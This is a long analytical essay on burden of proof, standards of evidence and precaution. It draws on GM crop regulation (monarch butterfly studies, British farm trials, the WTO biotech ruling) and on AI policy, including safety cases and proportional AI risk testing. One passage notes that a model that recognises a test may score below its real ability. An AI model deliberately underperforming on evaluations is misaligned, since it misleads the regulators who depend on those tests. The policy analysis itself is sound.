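Focusing on how a GM crop differs from its conventional counterpart can reveal a hazard, as it did with a soybean in the mid-1990s. Pioneer had added a Brazil nut gene to make soybeans more nutritious as animal feed. Julie Nordlee and colleagues tested the new protein on blood serum from nine people allergic to Brazil nuts, and antibodies from eight reacted to it. Three people also had skin-prick tests, and all three reacted to the GM soybean but not to the ordinary one. Pioneer abandoned the product. The test was easy to design because the gene came from a known allergen. For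 a protein that people have never eaten, assessors have only indirect evidence of whether it will cause allergies.

Millstone and colleagues were right that "substantially" had no definition in 1999, but European regulators have since supplied one. Under EU rules from 2013, a developer must grow the GM crop at eight or more sites, alongside its conventional counterpart and several other commercial varieties. Statisticians then test whether the GM crop differs from its counterpart and whether it falls within the range of the other varieties. The second test is important because comparing 60 substances at the usual 5% level should produce about three differences by chance alone. The rules also require a 90-day feeding study in rodents for each new GM event, which meets part of the demand for toxicology. Many toxicologists doubt that such a study adds much, because whole foods are hard to test.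 The comparisons also cannot detect a harmful substance that nobody thought to measure.

### The monarch butterfly

The best-known scare about a GM crop began with an experiment on about 75 monarch caterpillars. Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, which grows in and around American maize fields. John Losey, Linda Rayor and Maureen Carter of Cornell University dusted some milkweed leaves with Bt maize pollen and others with ordinary maize pollen, and left a third group clean. They put five three-day-old caterpillars on each leaf, with five leaves per treatment. After four days, 44% of the caterpillars on Bt pollen had died, and none of the others had. The survivors weighed less than half as much as the caterpillars on clean leaves.

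The result *Nature* published in May 1999 was evidence of a hazard but not yet an estimate of risk. Losey and colleagues had matched the dusting of pollen by eye to leaves from maize fields instead of counting the grains. The experiment also could not show how many wild caterpillars would encounter such a dose.

Over the next two years, American and Canadian researchers collected the missing data, with money from government and industry, and published them in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2001. Richard Hellmich and colleagues tested the toxicity of Bt maize pollens and found that only pollen from a type called event 176 consistently harmed the caterpillars. They also found that crushed fragments of the maize flower, which can get into a pollen sample during collection, could make harmless pollen look toxic. That might explain part of the Cornell result, since Losey's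 pollen came from a type other than event 176.

John Pleasants and colleagues measured exposure by counting pollen on milkweed leaves. They found an average of 171 grains per square centimetre inside maize fields and 14 grains two metres outside them. A single shower could wash off more than half of the pollen. Diane Stanley-Horn and colleagues put caterpillars on milkweed in real fields. Pollen from Bt11, a common type of Bt maize, had no detectable effect on survival, even at more than 500 grains per square centimetre. Pollen from event 176 reduced survival by 60% at 67 grains per square centimetre. An ordinary insecticide sprayed on non-GM sweetcorn also severely harmed the caterpillars.

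Mark Sears and colleagues combined these results by multiplying toxicity by exposure. This example uses their figure of 19% for the share of North American maize that was Bt and the 44% death rate from the Cornell laboratory, and the other numbers are invented. Suppose half of a region's caterpillars feed in or near maize, and 40% of those are feeding while the pollen falls. Then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.19, or 3.8%, of the region's caterpillars encounter Bt pollen. If the pollen kills 44% of those exposed, the region loses about 1.7% of its caterpillars. If only 1% of those exposed get a harmful dose, the region loses about four in 10,000. Sears and colleagues concluded that the effect of the Bt maize then on sale was negligible.

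That conclusion needed correcting because most of the field tests had lasted only a few days. In 2004, Galen Dively and colleagues exposed caterpillars to Bt pollen for the whole period when corn sheds it and found that 24% fewer of them became adults. Few monarchs are exposed for that long, so the estimated extra mortality across the Corn Belt was only 0.6%. Whether that is negligible depends partly on how well the monarch population is doing otherwise.

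The common types of Bt maize turned out to do little harm to monarchs through their pollen, so the usual account of this episode as a false alarm is about half right. But event 176 was toxic to monarchs at realistic doses, and American regulators had let farmers plant it for several years before anyone checked. It did little damage mainly because it never covered more than a small share of the maize area, under 2% by 2001, and its makers did not seek to renew its registration. The 2001 assessment covered only pollen, but herbicide-tolerant crops could also affect monarchs by letting farmers kill the milkweed.

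### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

British researchers had already begun to study that kind of effect in the Farm Scale Evaluations, which the government commissioned in 1999. These are probably the largest field experiment ever done on GM crops. Farmers split each field in two. On one half, chosen at random, they grew a GM herbicide-tolerant variety and sprayed it with the herbicide it tolerated (glyphosate for beet, glufosinate for maize and oilseed rape). On the other half they grew a conventional variety and controlled weeds as usual.

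The researchers counted weeds, the seeds that fell from them and the seeds in the soil. They trapped beetles, spiders and other small animals on the ground, and walked set routes to count bees and butterflies. With about 60 fields per crop, they expected at least an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold difference between the two halves. They published the results for the three spring-sown crops in October 2003 and those for winter oilseed rape in 2005.

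| Crop | Fields | Weeds in the GM half, compared with the conventional half | Insects in the GM half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | 66 | Weight and fallen seed between a third and a sixth as great | Fewer bees and butterflies |
| Spring oilseed rape | 67 | Weight and fallen seed between a third and a sixth as great | Fewer butterflies |
| Maize | 68 | Weight 82% greater, fallen seed 87% greater | Few differences |
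| Winter oilseed rape | 65 | Broad-leaved weeds: weight and fallen seed about a third as great. Grass weeds: three times the weight, nearly five times the seed | Fewer bees and butterflies in July |

Most groups of insects showed no clear difference. Springtails, tiny soil animals that feed on decaying matter, were more common in the GM half of the field for all four crops, presumably because they had more dead weeds to eat. After beet and spring rape, the soil of the GM half held about 20% fewer weed seeds, and the difference persisted into later seasons. Many farmland birds live on these seeds, so a loss repeated over many years and farms could harm them, but the experiment covered too small an area to measure effects on bird populations.

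The experiment had no plots of GM crops under conventional weed control, so it did not directly separate the effects of the gene from those of the herbicide. But the timing is fairly convincing evidence that the herbicide was responsible. Early in the season, the GM halves of the beet and rape fields had more weeds, because farmers had not yet sprayed them. In beet, the conventional halves had only about a fifth as many. The difference reversed after farmers first sprayed the GM crop. An inserted gene that itself harmed weeds or insects would not produce that pattern, or the opposite result in maize.

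Maize differed because most conventional maize farmers sprayed atrazine, a persistent weedkiller that left very little alive, so the glufosinate used on GM maize was milder. In beet and rape, the conventional herbicides were milder than those used on the GM crops. A different spraying schedule could also change the results. Alan Dewar and colleagues showed in 2003 that farmers who sprayed GM beet later, or only along the rows, could leave many more weeds for wildlife without losing yield. Farmers might not do this unless they were paid or required to.

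The European procedure can deal with such effects because the Directive lists changes in farming practice among the routes to harm. The American procedure deals with them less well. In a 2013 case about herbicide-tolerant alfalfa, a federal appeals court held that APHIS had no power to restrict the crop over increased herbicide use once it had found that the crop was not a plant pest. EPA regulates the herbicide, but under a different law. The European trigger for assessment also leaves a gap, because oilseed rape made herbicide-tolerant by an induced mutation could affect weeds in the same way but would not need this assessment.

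Whether the GM crops did harm also depends on the baseline and on who is judging, since farmers want fewer weeds. The researchers compared the GM crops with British farming in about 2000, and by that standard GM beet and rape were worse for wildlife and GM maize was better. But in 2003 the EU decided to withdraw atrazine, a herbicide used on conventional maize, which made the maize comparison out of date almost as soon as it appeared. Perry and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2004 and found that GM maize would keep some of its advantage without atrazine, but less. Compared with an organic field, all the GM crops might have looked harmful. The choice of crop also often mattered more than whether it was GM, so a farmer who replaced conventional beet with conventional maize could affect weeds more than one who switched to GM beet.

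The experiment could measure the differences, but not determine which baseline to use or how many weeds a field ought to have. The British government chose current practice as the baseline. In March 2004 it said it would oppose growing the GM beet and rape under the management used in the trials. It accepted the maize on condition that farmers managed it as in the trials and that its maker, Bayer, supplied new evidence once atrazine was no longer used. Bayer withdrew the maize three weeks later, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

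## Who must prove what, and how much evidence is enough

Britain accepted Bayer's GM maize only on condition that the company supplied new evidence. Bayer therefore bore the *burden of proof*, meaning that it would lose if the evidence was insufficient. The separate *standard of evidence* determines how strong the evidence must be before a regulator acts on it. A prosecutor and someone suing a neighbour both bear the burden of proof, but the prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the person suing usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

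Moving the burden of proof from the regulator to the company makes a system strict only if the standard of proof is also high. Suppose everyone accepts the 8% chance of harm in the release table. If the regulator has to show that the product is probably harmful, the product goes on sale. The product also goes on sale if the company only has to show that it is probably harmless. If the company has to show that the product is at least 95% likely to be harmless, the product stays off the market.

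The burden of proving safety matters most when evidence is missing. Companies have little reason to look for harm unless they bear that burden, but bearing it also gives them a reason to submit only flattering results. In the earlier example of noisy test scores, a threshold of 1 let through 16% of harmful products. If a company could run the test five times and report only the best score, a harmful product would pass 58% of the time. One remedy is to make companies announce studies before starting them, as the EU has done for applications to EFSA since 2021.

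### The break-even probability

The costs of the two possible errors imply a standard of evidence. Let G be the gain from releasing a harmless product, L the loss from releasing a harmful one and p the chance of harm. Release is worth (1 − p)G − pL and a ban is worth 0, so a regulator who goes by expected value should restrict the product when

p > G / (G + L).

In the release table this is 10 / (10 + 100), or about 9%. The same reasoning can justify a very high standard of proof. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

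The formula also shows where to set the threshold for a noisy test. In the earlier example, harmless products scored 0 on average and harmful ones 2, with a standard deviation of 1. The table uses an assumed 8% rate of harmful products and an assumed gain of 10 from releasing a harmless one.

| Loss if harmful | Restrict if the chance of harm is above | Restrict if the test score is above | Harmless products restricted | Harmful products allowed |
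|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2.22 | 1% | 59% |
| 100 | 9% | 1.07 | 14% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 1% | −0.08 | 53% | 2% |

A product that scores 1.5 should go on sale if the possible loss is 10 but not if it is 100. A regulator who waits for significance at the usual 5% level, which here means a score of 1.64, is in effect assuming that the possible loss is about 32. Probably few regulators who use that level have considered whether this assumption fits the product.

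### Inductive risk

Philosophers use the term *inductive risk* for the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain and they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. He compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We should want much stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound, because a mistake about the drug would be much worse.

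Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to others, without accepting or rejecting any hypothesis themselves. In the release table, the scientists would supply the 8% and a minister would supply the 10 and the 100. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 8% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 8%.

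Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in 2000 to decisions that scientists make long before they report a result. One of her examples is a study in which rats ate dioxin, a toxic by-product of some industrial processes, for two years. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed cancer. The 1990 review, which the paper industry sponsored, found fewer cancers. Some slides were borderline. Counting these as cancer makes false positives more likely and strict regulation easier to justify, while counting them as healthy has the opposite effects.

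Jeffrey's division of labour still seems worth having. Scientists can publish the borderline cases separately or give a range, so that the minister can see how much the estimate depends on those cases. But scientists make too many small choices to report every one, so some value judgements will remain in their estimates. Even with a perfect estimate of the chance of harm, someone would still have to decide how high a chance to accept.

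### Europe's moratorium on GM crops

The longest legal dispute over these questions began when the EU stopped approving GM crops. It approved none between October 1998 and 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Nobody formally adopted a moratorium, and the European Communities (EC), as the EU was then called in trade cases, denied that one existed.

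Six governments also banned some GM crops the EU had already approved. They used a "safeguard" clause in European law, which lets a country restrict an approved product if new information gives it reason to think the product is dangerous. Austria, Germany and Luxembourg, for example, banned event 176, the Bt maize whose pollen later proved toxic to monarch caterpillars.

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). They had a large stake in the outcome. The three countries had about 77% of the world's GM crop area in 2006, while Spain, the EU's leading grower, had 60,000 hectares (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007, *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*). The United States also worried that developing countries were copying Europe's restrictions.

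The complaint relied mainly on the Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Agreement, a WTO treaty about measures that protect people, animals and plants from dangers such as pests and contaminated food. ("Phytosanitary" refers to plant health.) The treaty lets governments choose their own level of protection, but they must have a scientific basis for their measures, normally a risk assessment, and must complete approval procedures "without undue delay". The complainants challenged how Europeans were applying their approval law, not the law itself.

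### The 2006 ruling

After three years, a WTO panel published a report of more than a thousand pages in September 2006, and nobody appealed. The University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006) reproduces the WTO's summary of the findings.

| Measure | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General moratorium, June 1999 to August 2003 | Caused undue delay | Neither new laws in preparation nor changing science justified halting every decision |
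| Delays to 27 particular products | Undue for 24 of them | The panel judged the reasons for each delay separately |
| National bans on approved crops | All broke the rules on risk assessment and scientific evidence | EU assessments had been favourable, and the governments had no other assessment that qualified |

The panel interpreted "undue delay" as an unjustifiable loss of time, so the reason for a delay mattered more than its length. One application for a GM potato had been pending for more than seven years, but the complainants had not established that the delay was undue. A government could take the time it reasonably needed to determine with adequate confidence whether a product met its requirements.

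Europe gave two reasons for a general halt, and the panel rejected both. The first was that existing law was inadequate and better rules on labelling and tracing were on the way. The panel answered that governments could have attached such requirements to individual approvals. The second was that the science was still developing. The panel accepted that a government may be cautious, but said that without limits, caution would "swallow the discipline" of deciding on time. A government with too little evidence can still make a decision, such as a provisional restriction.

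The panel did not test the moratorium against the treaty's scientific requirements. According to *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), a summary on InforMEA, a UN-hosted database of environmental law, the panel regarded the moratorium as a procedural decision to postpone approvals, not as a health measure. The trade lawyer Sungjoon Cho criticises this in *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, written for the American Society of International Law. He argues that the panel could have treated the moratorium as an application of the approval law, which it did consider a health measure, and that by not doing so it avoided the harder question of whether the moratorium had a scientific basis.

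### Provisional measures under Article 5.7

Europe defended the national bans under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, the treaty's main provision for precaution. Oliva and Zarrilli list four conditions, and a provisional measure must meet all of them.

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government adopts the measure on the basis of the pertinent information that is available.
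3. The government seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

The last two conditions stop a government from citing ignorance indefinitely while doing nothing to reduce it. They are stricter than the European Commission's conditions from 2000, which tied review to scientific progress rather than a period of time.

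The dispute was about the first condition. Europe argued that whether evidence is sufficient depends on its purpose, so a legislature that has chosen a high level of protection may need more evidence than one that has chosen a low one. This is essentially the argument from inductive risk. The panel rejected it and held that evidence is insufficient only if it is too weak to allow an adequate risk assessment. The EU's scientific committees had already carried out assessments, so the governments could not use Article 5.7.

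For example, suppose the EU's scientists estimate that a crop has a 2% chance of causing harm. One government expects a loss of 100 from a harmful crop and another expects a loss of 1,000, and both expect a gain of 10 from a harmless one. Their break-even probabilities of harm are about 9% and 1%, so the first should accept the crop and the second should restrict it. On the panel's interpretation, the second government cannot call its restriction provisional, because the evidence was good enough for the scientists to estimate the 2%.

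A government might still defend a restriction under the ordinary rules by explaining why the uncertainties in an assessment justify more caution. The panel allowed for this, but found that Europe had not identified such uncertainties in the assessments or explained why they warranted the bans. The ruling therefore leaves more room for precaution than it first appears to, but it requires a cautious government to do its own scientific work, or at least to engage with someone else's.

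In 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, took a more flexible approach in a case about beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. It held that once-sufficient evidence can become insufficient if new studies call the earlier conclusions into question. It also held that an international standard does not prevent a country from using Article 5.7 if it wants more protection. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, expected this decision to reduce the importance of the biotech panel's findings.

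The burden of proof moved several times as a GM crop went through these procedures. A company had to prove its case to get European approval. After approval, a government that wanted a ban had to justify it. At the WTO, the panel treated Article 5.7 as a right rather than an exception, so the complaining countries had to prove that the bans did not qualify under it. Prior approval also matters in EU courts. Purnhagen and Wesseler cite a 2017 case involving Giorgio Fidenato, an Italian farmer who had planted MON 810 maize despite a national ban, in which the Court of Justice applied the precautionary principle less strictly because the maize had already been through an authorisation procedure.

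### What the panel did not decide

The panel did not say whether GM crops were safe, though people on both sides treated its ruling as a verdict on GM food. According to Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU*, the case also did not cover whether GM products are "like" conventional ones, whether Europe may require approval for them, or whether its product-by-product procedure is lawful.

The panel also declined to say whether the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. In its report, WTO's *European Communities* (2006), it called the principle's legal status "unsettled" and said it did not need to resolve the matter. It did not use the Cartagena Protocol to interpret the SPS Agreement either. The United States had not signed the Protocol, and Canada and Argentina had signed but not ratified it. The panel held that it had to take another treaty into account only if every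 WTO member was bound by it, which will seldom be true. Oliva and Zarrilli point out that this left developing countries in a difficult position if they had written their GM laws to fit the Protocol.

Howse and Horn think that the panel could have paid more attention to the limits of the EU's assessments, because at least some of the national bans followed a serious second look at the science. They concede that this would have been a hard case for deference. They also stress that the companies held much of the information about what risks to look for, had an interest in making those risks seem small, and were not parties to the case. A WTO panel can consult scientists but cannot summon a company's staff or make them disclose their studies.

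The ruling only partly changed European practice. In December 2006 a large majority of EU governments voted to let Austria keep its bans on two GM maize varieties. The EU authorised 34 GM products between the start of the case and December 2010, according to the University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 17 December 2010* (2010), but the United States was still complaining about delays. In 2015 the EU gave governments the right to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. This seems more honest where the real objection is not scientific, because a government that dislikes industrial farming no longer has to present its objection as a finding about toxicology.

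### Evidence-based AI policy

AI policymakers face a similar problem with less time to solve it. Bengio and colleagues say the evidence dilemma arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Researchers needed about two years to find out whether Bt pollen threatened monarch butterflies, and farmers were still growing most of the same types of maize by then, but an AI model may be obsolete after two years.

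Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI leads governments to neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to document familiar and measurable harms than new or diffuse ones. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell still want governments to use evidence, and they want the first regulations to produce it. They propose 15 goals, including registering models, reporting incidents, having outsiders assess risks and protecting whistleblowers.

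The claim that companies hold much of the evidence is well supported for closed models. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) note in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* that providers typically keep their datasets, model designs, weights and training procedures private, while the regulator has to prove that they broke the rules. The claim is only half true for open-weight models, because anyone can test the weights, and forcing the developer to disclose its records would not reveal how people use the model.

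Whether demanding evidence favours inaction depends on the default. A high standard of evidence favours the seller if a product may be sold until someone proves it harmful, but favours a ban if the product needs approval first. Pioneer, for example, waited more than a decade for permission to grow maize 1507 in Europe. Most countries have let developers publish model weights without prior approval, so Casper and colleagues are right that demanding evidence favours inaction in AI. The historical examples of tobacco and fossil fuels are weaker support, because both did turn out to be harmful. A fair test would also include products whose makers asked for more evidence and turned out to be right.

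Rishi Bommasani and 19 other researchers support evidence-based policy but reach similar practical conclusions in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025). Both groups want policy to generate evidence as well as follow it. Bommasani and his colleagues want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to be more open about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers who test models.

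In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) identifies a gap between gathering better evidence and using it to make decisions. NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet researchers still knew very little about basic matters such as what people use AI models for. Several bodies summarise the evidence, but Bommasani knew of none with an established process for getting AI scientists to agree on what it shows. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors debate until they agree, or else describe their disagreement in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities.

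A body like this could help regulators by narrowing the range of credible estimates. An agreed figure would greatly help the regulator in the release table, whose two experts favour opposite decisions. But regulators should not wait for consensus before acting. If experts' estimates of the chance of harm ranged from 15% to 60%, the experts would be far from a consensus, but every estimate would still favour a ban.

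### The case against speculative restrictions

Others think AI policy is already too cautious. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, notes that OpenAI released an open model two days before GPT-5, its stronger closed model. Meta, long a champion of open models, had also suggested that it might keep its most capable future models closed. Both companies cited uncertain risks. The commentary argues that if keeping the best models closed becomes normal, businesses and public agencies will have to rent essential technology from a few firms without being able to inspect or change it. To show what openness allows, it reports that developers had shared more than 140,000 adapted versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

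The commentary therefore argues that open release should be the default. A government should restrict a model only if the risk is unacceptable, no cheaper measure would reduce it enough, and the evidence meets a minimum level of confidence. In support, it cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which described expert disagreement or unclear real-world effects for loss of control, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

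Some of its premises hold up well. Licensing and liability rules burden open developers more than closed ones, because open developers cannot control what others do with their weights. Organizations other than AI developers can also reduce the risk. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders, whichever model a customer has used.

The claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages quickly became outdated. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in cyber operations. Several developers also could not rule out that their models would help novices with biological weapons. This is weak evidence of danger, but it makes it hard to be confident that the advantage is negligible.

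A more serious problem is that the commentary describes risk as the product of probability, consequence and confidence in the estimates. Suppose a regulator's best estimate of the chance of harm in the release table is 20%. The expected gain from release is then 8 and the expected loss is 20, which favours a ban. If the regulator is only 30% confident in the estimate and multiplies the loss by 0.3, the loss shrinks to 6 and release looks better. But low confidence means the true chance of harm could be higher or lower, so it is a reason to look for more evidence rather than to discount the harm. The commentary also does not discount the prediction that businesses will come to depend on a few firms, although that is uncertain too.

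It also says that nobody would accept restrictions on groceries or electricity without specific and compelling evidence of harm. But in many countries a company has to show that a new food additive is safe before selling it. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a powerful AI model is more like ordinary groceries or a new additive.

The commentary accepts more regulation than its title suggests. It would allow governments, if necessary, to require developers of leading models to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with public testing bodies and document their decision. Casper and colleagues want much the same. The remaining disagreement is over models whose evaluations are inconclusive. Developers could publish such models under the commentary's approach, but not if they bore the burden of proof.

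### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The operator writes it and the regulator looks for faults in it. British regulators have long used safety cases for nuclear plants, and extended them to offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator, who knows the system best, does most of the work of identifying the necessary precautions, which regulators would have to do themselves if they used a checklist.

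Several researchers have proposed safety cases for advanced AI. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer can make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The developer of an open-weight model has fewer options because users can remove many of the control measures and retrain the model, so a safety case for misuse has to rely mostly on showing that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe.

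An inability argument for an open-weight model might need four claims to be true:

- The tests cover the dangerous tasks that matter.
- The testers drew out everything the model can do.
- Further training by users would not add the missing abilities.
- Tools invented later would not add them either.

A safety case can fall short even when each of its claims is convincing. If each of the four claims is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 81%. To reach 91%, each would have to be almost 98% likely. The remaining 19% is the chance that at least one claim is false, not the chance of a disaster, because a model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety fails. The claim about later tools is probably the hardest to support, because it requires knowledge of techniques that do not exist yet.

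A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its recently completed safety case had missed the danger. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because Nimrods had flown for more than thirty years. The regulator therefore needs enough expertise to challenge a safety case, and critics whom the developer does not pay.

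Singh and colleagues examine another way to put the burden on developers. It relies on what developers privately know about their models, so the regulator does not have to learn how the models work. Suppose a company must pay a fee of 1 to enter the market and receives a licence worth 5 if its model passes a test. If a safe model passes 84% of the time, its developer can expect 4.2 in return for the fee. If an unsafe model passes 16% of the time, its developer can expect only 0.8, which is less than the fee, and does better to stay out.

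They prove that such a scheme can separate compliant from non-compliant providers perfectly only if any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Many sensible rules fail this condition. Suppose a medical model must be right at least 70% of the time for both children and adults. One model scores 95% for children and 50% for adults, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. A company that sends each question to one of them at random scores 72.5% for both groups and passes without improving either model.

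The scheme also assumes that developers know how their models will perform and care about the value of the licence. In Singh and colleagues' main version, the licence limits the price a provider may charge. That limit would not deter a developer who gives the weights away. Fines, used in another version, might deter that developer if the regulator can enforce them.

### Proportionality as a limit on the burden

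Without a limit, a regulator could always ask for another test. In EU law the limit is *proportionality*, which requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to the tests that the EU now requires from developers of the most advanced AI models. Some of these researchers work for the European Commission's AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

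A test is *suitable* if it provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, rigorous, relevant to that risk and able to detect differences between models, so a test that every model passes is of little use. A test is *necessary* if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. It is *balanced* if its burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information.

A regulator could use up to three tests, in stages, to assess whether an AI model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap, but it shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw. BountyBench is closer to the work of a security expert and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. The regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval and stop if the model fails, since a model that cannot exploit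 a flaw it has been shown is unlikely to find one by itself. If the model passes, the regulator would move on to the more demanding tests until it is confident enough in its estimate of the risk.

Using a cheap test to decide whether a model needs more testing is a sensible way to combine precaution with economy, but only if the test can reliably clear a model. A model that recognises the test may score below its real ability. If its weights are open, someone may also train it further after a low score. A regulator should therefore be slower to stop testing an open-weight model than a closed one.

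The release table gives a numerical example of proportionality. A perfect and immediate test would let the regulator release the product only if it was harmless, which would raise the expected value from 1.2 to 9.2, so the test is worth up to 8. If the chance of harm were 0.1% instead of 8%, the same test would be worth only 0.1, and requiring an expensive one would waste the developer's money. Nobody can yet do this calculation properly for an AI model, and Mougan and colleagues accept that the final balance requires a value judgement.

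They also suggest weighing the burden against the developer's size and capacity. This is fair to small companies, but a small company's model can do as much damage as an equally capable one from a large company. If a small developer can't afford a necessary test, a public testing body could run it.

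## What thirty years of genetically modified crops showed

In the mid-1990s, regulators could not calculate whether a given test of a GM crop was worth its cost, because nobody had yet grown the crops on a large scale. Farmers have now grown them for thirty years. By 2015, insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant varieties covered about 12% of the world's planted cropland, according to the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the broadest official review of the evidence. Some of the early fears have come true, some have not, and a few are still hard to test.

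### Fears about health

The evidence so far has not supported the fear that GM food would make people ill. The National Academies' committee compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people have eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where they eat much less of it. It found no sign that GM food had changed the rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, autism or food allergies. Livestock records from before and after farmers switched to GM feed showed no harm to the animals either.

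In the best-known study on the other side, Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported in 2012 that rats fed a herbicide-tolerant maize developed more tumours. They used groups of only ten rats, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway. The journal retracted the paper in 2013, and another journal republished it the next year. Researchers funded by the EU then fed the same maize to rats for two years and reported no adverse effects in 2019.

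None of this could reveal a small effect. If GM food raised the rate of a common disease by 2%, nobody could detect that by comparing countries whose rates already differ by 10% for other reasons. The committee said that any new food, GM or not, may have subtle effects that careful study misses. Ludlow and colleagues are more confident, and cite 4,485 risk assessments that governments had completed by the end of 2019. However, many of these cover the same crops in different countries, often using the same company data, so they amount to far fewer than 4,485 independent tests.

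### What farmers gained

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies of soybeans, maize and cotton. The table gives the average difference between GM and non-GM crops.

| | All GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22% | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −37% | −42% | +2% (not significant) |
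| Cost of pesticide | −39% | −43% | −25% |
| Farmer's profit | +68% | +69% | +64% (not significant) |

The often-quoted figures in the first column depend heavily on what researchers chose to study. Of the 121 results on pesticide quantity, 108 were for insect-resistant crops, although herbicide tolerance is the more widely planted trait. If the two traits counted equally, the average reduction would be about 20% instead of 37%, and the yield gain would be 17%. Klümper and Qaim also could not weight the studies by precision, because many did not report their sample sizes or variances.

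Critics suspect that industry funding inflates such results. Klümper and Qaim found that industry-funded studies reported yield gains 1.7 percentage points higher than other studies, which was not statistically significant, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true difference could be about 12 points. Farm surveys may also overstate the gains from GM seed, as the National Academies point out, because the farmers who buy it may be better farmers to begin with.

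But comparing neighbours understates the benefit of Bt maize when most farmers in a region plant it, because the pest becomes rarer on everyone's land. William Hutchison and colleagues estimated in 2010 that Bt maize had been worth almost $7 billion to farmers in five Midwestern states over 14 years, and that nearly two thirds of this went to farmers who had not planted it.

The newest global estimate, from *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (Brookes, 2026), is much larger, with a total gain in farm income of $384.9 billion, or $106 per hectare. Slightly more than half went to developing countries. Brookes works for a consultancy, and the seed industry helped to fund earlier estimates in this series. The National Academies found that the crops had generally paid off for farmers, but found no sign in American statistics that yields of maize, soybeans or cotton had begun to rise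 faster. Both can be true, since a crop that loses less to insects can raise a farmer's income without changing the long-term trend in yields.

### Insects that resist the Bt protein

Biologists expected insects to evolve resistance to Bt crops because a moth had already become resistant to Bt sprays. The EPA therefore required American farmers to plant a *refuge* of non-Bt plants near their Bt crop, beginning with cotton in 1996.

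A refuge works best when the plant makes a high dose of the protein. If one in a thousand copies of a gene in the pest population confers resistance, and an insect needs two copies to survive a high dose, only about one caterpillar in a million is fully resistant. If a million caterpillars are spread evenly over an area that is 80% Bt crop and 20% refuge, fewer than one on average survives on the Bt crop, while 200,000 feed safely in the refuge. Any resistant moth will almost certainly mate with a moth from the refuge. Their offspring have at most one copy of the gene, so the high dose kills them. If the dose is too low and one copy is enough, about 1,600 caterpillars survive on the Bt crop, and resistance spreads much faster.

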